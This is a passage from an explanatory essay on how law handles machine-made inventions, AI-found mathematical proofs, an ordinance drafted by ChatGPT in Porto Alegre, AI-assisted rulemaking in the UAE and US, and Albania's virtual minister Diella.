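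But the people who pay for the machine do respond to incentives, and finding an invention may be the cheapest part of the work. A program might propose a promising drug for a few dollars, while testing it in patients can cost hundreds of millions. No company will pay for the trials if competitors can sell copies as soon as the drug succeeds. A picture needs no trials, so the case for leaving machine-made results unprotected is much stronger for copyright than for patents. Even drugs can be protected without patents, since the United States already bars generic manufacturers from relying on a new drug's trial data for several years.

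The other objection is that the rule encourages people to hide what the machine did. The patent office presumes that the inventors named on an application are the real ones. According to ETCentric's *Patent Office Updates Guidelines for Inventions Created by AI*, Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, expects that "applicants will lie about who made AI-generated inventions" and that their patents will be in trouble if they reach court. The people who know what the machine did have good reason to keep quiet, as does a judge who lets AI write a ruling. An honest company could instead keep a machine-made process secret, which would deprive the public of the explanation that patents are meant to secure.

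Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that copyright's human-author rule will have little practical effect, because the person who used the AI can nominally count as the author. If so, the rule mostly penalises people who admit that an AI produced the work. A legislature could remove the reason to lie by creating a separate, shorter right for results that no human devised. Britain's copyright statute of 1988 did something similar, giving computer-generated works 50 years of protection and treating whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. A similar right for inventions would make most sense if it went only to those who had paid to test them.

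### What makes a contribution human

Courts have held that DABUS cannot be an inventor because the statutes require a human. In *Not Quite Like Us?*, Gervais (2023) imagines DABUS asking the American court for a better reason, and finds that most of the obvious tests for distinguishing humans from machines fail. A test of what they can produce would not work, because machines now match people at many tasks that once seemed to require a human mind. A rationality test fails because people are often irrational, and a language test fails because machines also use language. Requiring a minimum share of human DNA would give odd results for someone with artificial limbs.

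Gervais concludes that people think differently from machines, even though a machine may arrive at the same idea and may have a kind of understanding. Human thought combines reason with emotion and depends on physical sensation, so a scientist's hunch comes from a brain that is part of a living body.

This argument explains what is human about a contribution better than it explains why the law should reward only human contributions. Thaler's container would work equally well whoever designed it, and a patent rewards a useful product and a clear description of it. The argument suits art better, since many people value a picture partly because it expresses somebody's experience, but copyright also covers routine company brochures. The test would also be hard to apply, because an official who sees only the finished image can't tell how anyone was thinking when it was made.

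### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Nobody can own a theorem, so mathematicians are rewarded mainly with credit and jobs. In 2026 machines began to do much of the work that earns these rewards. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026). In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem about prime numbers. The blogger djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

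STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, responded with experimental rules for its 2027 edition. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and all submissions are public and carry their authors' names. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, while the list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November.

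The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), it called the cap a stopgap and reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). A limit per person can't hold down the total if more people submit. It also doesn't ensure that anyone understands the papers, and it delays a mathematician with three results to post, however good they are.

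STOC's rule is harder to justify than it first appears, because a correct proof is valid whoever found it. Afrouzi argued that a decision in a hard legal case is right partly because a proper process produced it, but this is not true of mathematical proofs. A checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

The checker can't verify that the formal statement means what people think it means. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone mistakenly defined "prime" to include every odd number, Lean would accept a trivial proof, and the conjecture would remain open. A person, or at least another reliable system, has to check the definitions. This requires understanding what the proof is supposed to establish, which is usually much easier than understanding the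 proof.

A better reason is that mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. In 1976 a computer helped prove that four colours are enough for any map, by checking well over a thousand cases. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy that followed reflected people's wish to understand why the result was true, and had little to do with doubts about it. Understanding also lets them use an idea elsewhere. When OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying large tables of numbers in October 2026, outside researchers re-proved it, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

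This is a reason for somebody to study the proof, though not necessarily the person who submits it. The case for requiring an author's explanation is that conferences not only spread results but also give researchers credit, which universities use when hiring. A paper used to be good evidence that its author could do the work, but it no longer is. Fortnow reported in *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) that a group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

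Live questions are a better test than a video, because an author could rehearse a script written by AI. Still, STOC's rule has an advantage over the conception test in patent law. It depends on whether an author understands the result now, rather than on who conceived it, so a researcher who has mastered a machine's proof has less reason to hide its source. But the rule excludes correct proofs that no author can explain. Whoever finds such a proof could still publish it in a library of machine-checked proofs that requires no human author, and someone could explain it later.

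## Machines in law-making and government office

Legislators, unlike authors at the STOC conference, do not have to explain texts they may not have written. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT. Of the councillors who voted for it, only its proposer knew that ChatGPT had written it.

### An ordinance written by ChatGPT

The councillor, Ramiro Rosário, had asked ChatGPT for a law to stop the city's water department charging owners for a new meter when someone steals the old one. His request was under 300 characters long, and ChatGPT answered in 15 seconds, according to Scottish Legal News' *Brazil*. The draft had eight articles and a statement of reasons. Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Rosário did not notice the draft was incomplete until the council's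 drafting staff warned him. He then asked ChatGPT for more.

The draft also exempted owners from water bills until they had a new meter, which Rosário had not asked for but liked and kept. Several committees examined the bill, all 36 councillors voted for it and the mayor signed it. It took effect on 23 November, and six days later Rosário revealed how he had produced it. According to To Vima, he had picked a boring subject so that the bill would pass easily. Fox News quotes him as saying that if he had revealed its origin earlier, it "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". The council's president called the ordinance a dangerous precedent but accepted that no law forbade it, and nobody seems to have challenged it in court.

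### What makes a law the people's own

Eidenmüller's claim that humans have always made the law can mean that they enact it or that they think it through. If enacting it is enough, a law belongs to the people whenever their elected representatives validly vote for it, whoever wrote it. Officials have long drafted laws for legislators, and Rosário pointed out that councillors often copy a similar law from another city. On this view, the ordinance is as legitimate as any other. The council can repeal it, and residents who dislike it can vote against the councillors who passed it.

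The secrecy complicates this answer. The councillors could read the text, so nobody deceived them about what the law would do. But people decide how carefully to read something partly by who wrote it. A councillor who trusted her colleague and the drafting staff might have skimmed eight articles about water meters but read every line if she had known a 2023 chatbot wrote them. Rosário explained that he kept quiet because he expected his colleagues to care, which is a good argument for disclosure.

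If lawmakers must also understand and weigh a law before passing it, the ordinance is harder to defend, though not as hard as it first seems. Rosário chose its purpose, and the text was short and simple enough for anyone to follow. He evidently had not read the first draft properly, but he did consider the added exemption before keeping it. It is doubtful that many of his colleagues did. They passed the bill unanimously, but it was deliberately boring, so their vote is poor evidence of scrutiny.

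The exemption deserved some debate. Suppose a household normally pays 100 reais a month and the department takes two months to replace a stolen meter. Each theft then costs the city the meter and 200 reais in revenue, and other customers or taxpayers have to cover the loss. Brazil has more than 5,500 municipalities. If several hundred of them asked the same model for this law, they might all adopt the same exemption without debating it. Provisions also spread when cities copy each other, but in that case a person had to think of the provision first.

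Still, a law's validity can't depend on whether legislators understood it. In March 2018 the US House of Representatives passed a 2,232-page spending bill less than a day after its leaders published it, and no member could have read it properly. If courts required understanding, they would have to investigate what each legislator had in mind, and they would invalidate a great deal of human-written law. It would be more practical to expect a bill's sponsor to explain every provision before the vote. Rosário could probably have explained the exemption, but not a draft he hadn't noticed was incomplete.

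### Faster drafting in the Emirates and Washington

In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a much larger plan, which would use AI to help write new laws and revise existing ones. The cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run it. The system is meant to link federal and local laws with court rulings and data on public services, track the laws' effects and regularly suggest amendments. The government expected the system to make law-making up to 70% faster. It is not clear whether the system wrote the first draft of any law now in force.

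In the United Arab Emirates, the cabinet prepares federal bills, a partly elected council gives advice, and the rulers of the seven emirates make the final decision. Because voters do not choose the people who enact federal law, the plan takes little power from them, but it could shift influence within the government. A program that suggests which laws to change helps set the agenda, and a minister who receives 50 suggestions a month will seldom check whether it omitted other laws that need changing.

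In the United States, Congress gives agencies the power to write binding regulations, so elected legislators never vote on most of their text. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. Staff recalled a presenter saying that Gemini could do 80–90% of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

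In August 2026 former federal officials warned that courts might overturn agency actions that involved AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the Albanian government's public services website. In September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister that would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Its avatar then addressed parliament from a screen, saying that it was "constitutional" even though it might not be human, DW reports.

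It is doubtful that Diella can legally be a minister. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for election to parliament, so they must be adult citizens. The leader of the opposition's parliamentary group called Diella's status unconstitutional, according to Value the Markets' *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*. But a decree makes Prime Minister Rama responsible for the virtual ministry's "establishment and functioning", so he is legally answerable for what Diella does. Kayser-Bril concludes in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella is "not really part of the government".

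The main lawsuit over Albania's virtual minister concerns the use of an actor's face and voice for the avatar. The actor, Anila Bisha, says she agreed only to a year as the website's assistant. She asked a court to suspend the use of her likeness and award her €1 million, according to Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*. The government rejects her claims.

A corruption case is more damaging to the idea behind Diella. Prosecutors have charged the director and deputy director of the agency that developed it with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) notes that prosecutors had not indicted anyone by August and that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. Even so, the people who choose a program's criteria and data can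 still take bribes, even if the program cannot. Kayser-Bril argues that an opaque program could make collusion easier to hide, because its operators could favour a bidder without leaving a trace. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable.

In November 2026 Albania's public broadcaster still called Diella a minister (Kalemi 2026, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). That month the government presented a new system of centralised procurement. Rama said that technology would support every stage but humans would still make the decisions (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). Diella, which he had first described as a minister in charge of tenders, had become a tool for decision support.

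| Example | Part played by AI | Who knew | Who gives the result legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre | Wrote the ordinance | Apparently only the sponsor, until after it took effect | The council and the mayor |
| United Arab Emirates | Is meant to draft laws and suggest amendments | Everyone, since the government announced it | The country's rulers |
| US Transportation Department | Drafts regulations for staff to edit | Staff, and the public once the press reported it | The department, under powers from Congress |
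| Albania | Supports procurement; no public evidence that it decides anything alone | Everyone | Rama and human officials |

Voters have rarely had the chance to choose a machine. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot make the decisions. He received 327 of about 11,500 votes, by Kayser-Bril's count, though an unknown candidate might have done as badly without the chatbot.

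### Rules that citizens cannot follow

The philosopher John Danaher described a wider danger in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), using "algocracy" to mean rule by algorithms. He argued that public decisions are legitimate only if the people they affect can, to some extent, understand how the government makes them and take part. Governments will be tempted to rely on algorithms because these often give better results. As the algorithms become too complex to follow, people lose the ability to understand decisions or take part in them, even if the results improve. Danaher considered remedies such as human review but was pessimistic about them, since a reviewer who can't follow an algorithm can do little to check it.

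One reply is that most citizens already cannot understand the law. Few taxpayers could read their country's tax code, and fewer know who wrote it or why. If this made law illegitimate, most modern states would have been illegitimate long before anyone used AI.

The reply is a good argument against requiring every citizen to understand every law, but Danaher's worry can be based on the weaker requirement that somebody be able to understand the law on the citizen's behalf. A taxpayer can hire an accountant, and an opposition politician can ask a minister why a clause is there. Neither kind of help would be any use to a company that lost a tender because of a score that even the program's developers could not interpret.

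The worry therefore applies much more to Diella, as Rama first presented it, than to the ordinance in Porto Alegre. The ordinance is an ordinary text that anyone can read, criticise and campaign to repeal, and people apply it. Machine authorship does not make a law harder to follow, and a language model could even explain the tax code to people who can't afford an accountant.

Albania plans to give 83 members of parliament an AI assistant each by the end of 2026, according to McCarthy Tétrault. The assistants would summarise proceedings that members had missed and suggest responses during debates. The summaries would keep members better informed, but the suggested responses would give AI a part in the debate itself. If drafters also used AI, a law could pass after a debate in which AI had supplied both the bill's text and the objections to it.

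### What administrative law requires of a delegate

Legislatures already hand power to bodies they do not fully understand. An agency usually knows more about its field than the legislators who created it or the judges who review it, and it may drift from its purpose. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, proposes using the law that controls such agencies to decide when people may leave the governance of AI to AI systems. He draws five lessons from American administrative law, which he calls preliminary:

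- **Balance.** Too much interference wastes the delegate's expertise, and too little lets it pursue the wrong goals.
- **Limited purpose.** Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and be explicit when it delegates questions of great importance. Some matters, such as military use of autonomous AI, might need human design or close human supervision.
- **Process.** An agency must consider the evidence and give its true reasons, not a justification invented afterwards. Courts can check this even when they cannot judge whether the result is right.
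- **Public participation.** People affected by a proposed rule can comment on it, and they often know things that the agency doesn't.
- **Comparative expertise.** Relying on someone more competent is often sensible.

Caputo thinks an AI system could work out the threshold at which a developer must fully evaluate a model's risks, although an accountable person might still have to accept or reject that threshold. His approach is more flexible than the German test of discretion because it would let a machine make judgement calls if the machine had clear guidance and people could check its work.

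Caputo meant his criteria for rules about AI, but they also apply to the Transportation Department, which would be passing on part of a power that Congress delegated to it. The department's plan did poorly on the criterion of limited purpose. At the demonstration, the presenter only typed in keywords for a topic, and one employee recalled that the resulting document seemed to lack the text of the regulation. Zerzan told colleagues, "We want good enough," which provides no principle for checking a draft.

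The plan was weakest in its treatment of the reasons for a rule. Staff recalled the presenter dismissing most of what goes into the preambles of regulations as "word salad", but agencies use preambles to explain their decisions, and courts take those explanations seriously. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the same department's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because the department had not adequately explained the repeal. If officials choose a rule for one reason and Gemini writes a more respectable reason in the preamble, the preamble is a justification invented afterwards. Officials who choose a rule only because Gemini proposed it have no reason of their own to give. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports similar concerns that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

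The public could still participate, since the department must normally still publish its proposals and respond to significant comments. Participation would mean less if a program also read the comments and drafted the replies. Agencies already use AI to sort comments, which helps when there are thousands, but the sorting can cause staff to miss one from an engineer who has spotted a dangerous mistake.

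The best argument for the plan is that the department is short of expertise. It had lost almost 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, so the realistic alternative to Gemini may be an overstretched office. Critics' complaints about invented text will also become weaker as models improve, and the department could test this by having experts compare drafts without knowing who wrote them.

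Officials could meet most of Caputo's criteria by writing down what a rule should achieve, and why, before asking Gemini for a draft, though this would take up some of the time they hoped to save. American courts generally require reasons from agencies but not from legislatures such as elected councils. A court could therefore strike down a rule about water meters that nobody had thought through if an agency issued it, but uphold the same rule if an elected council had voted for it.
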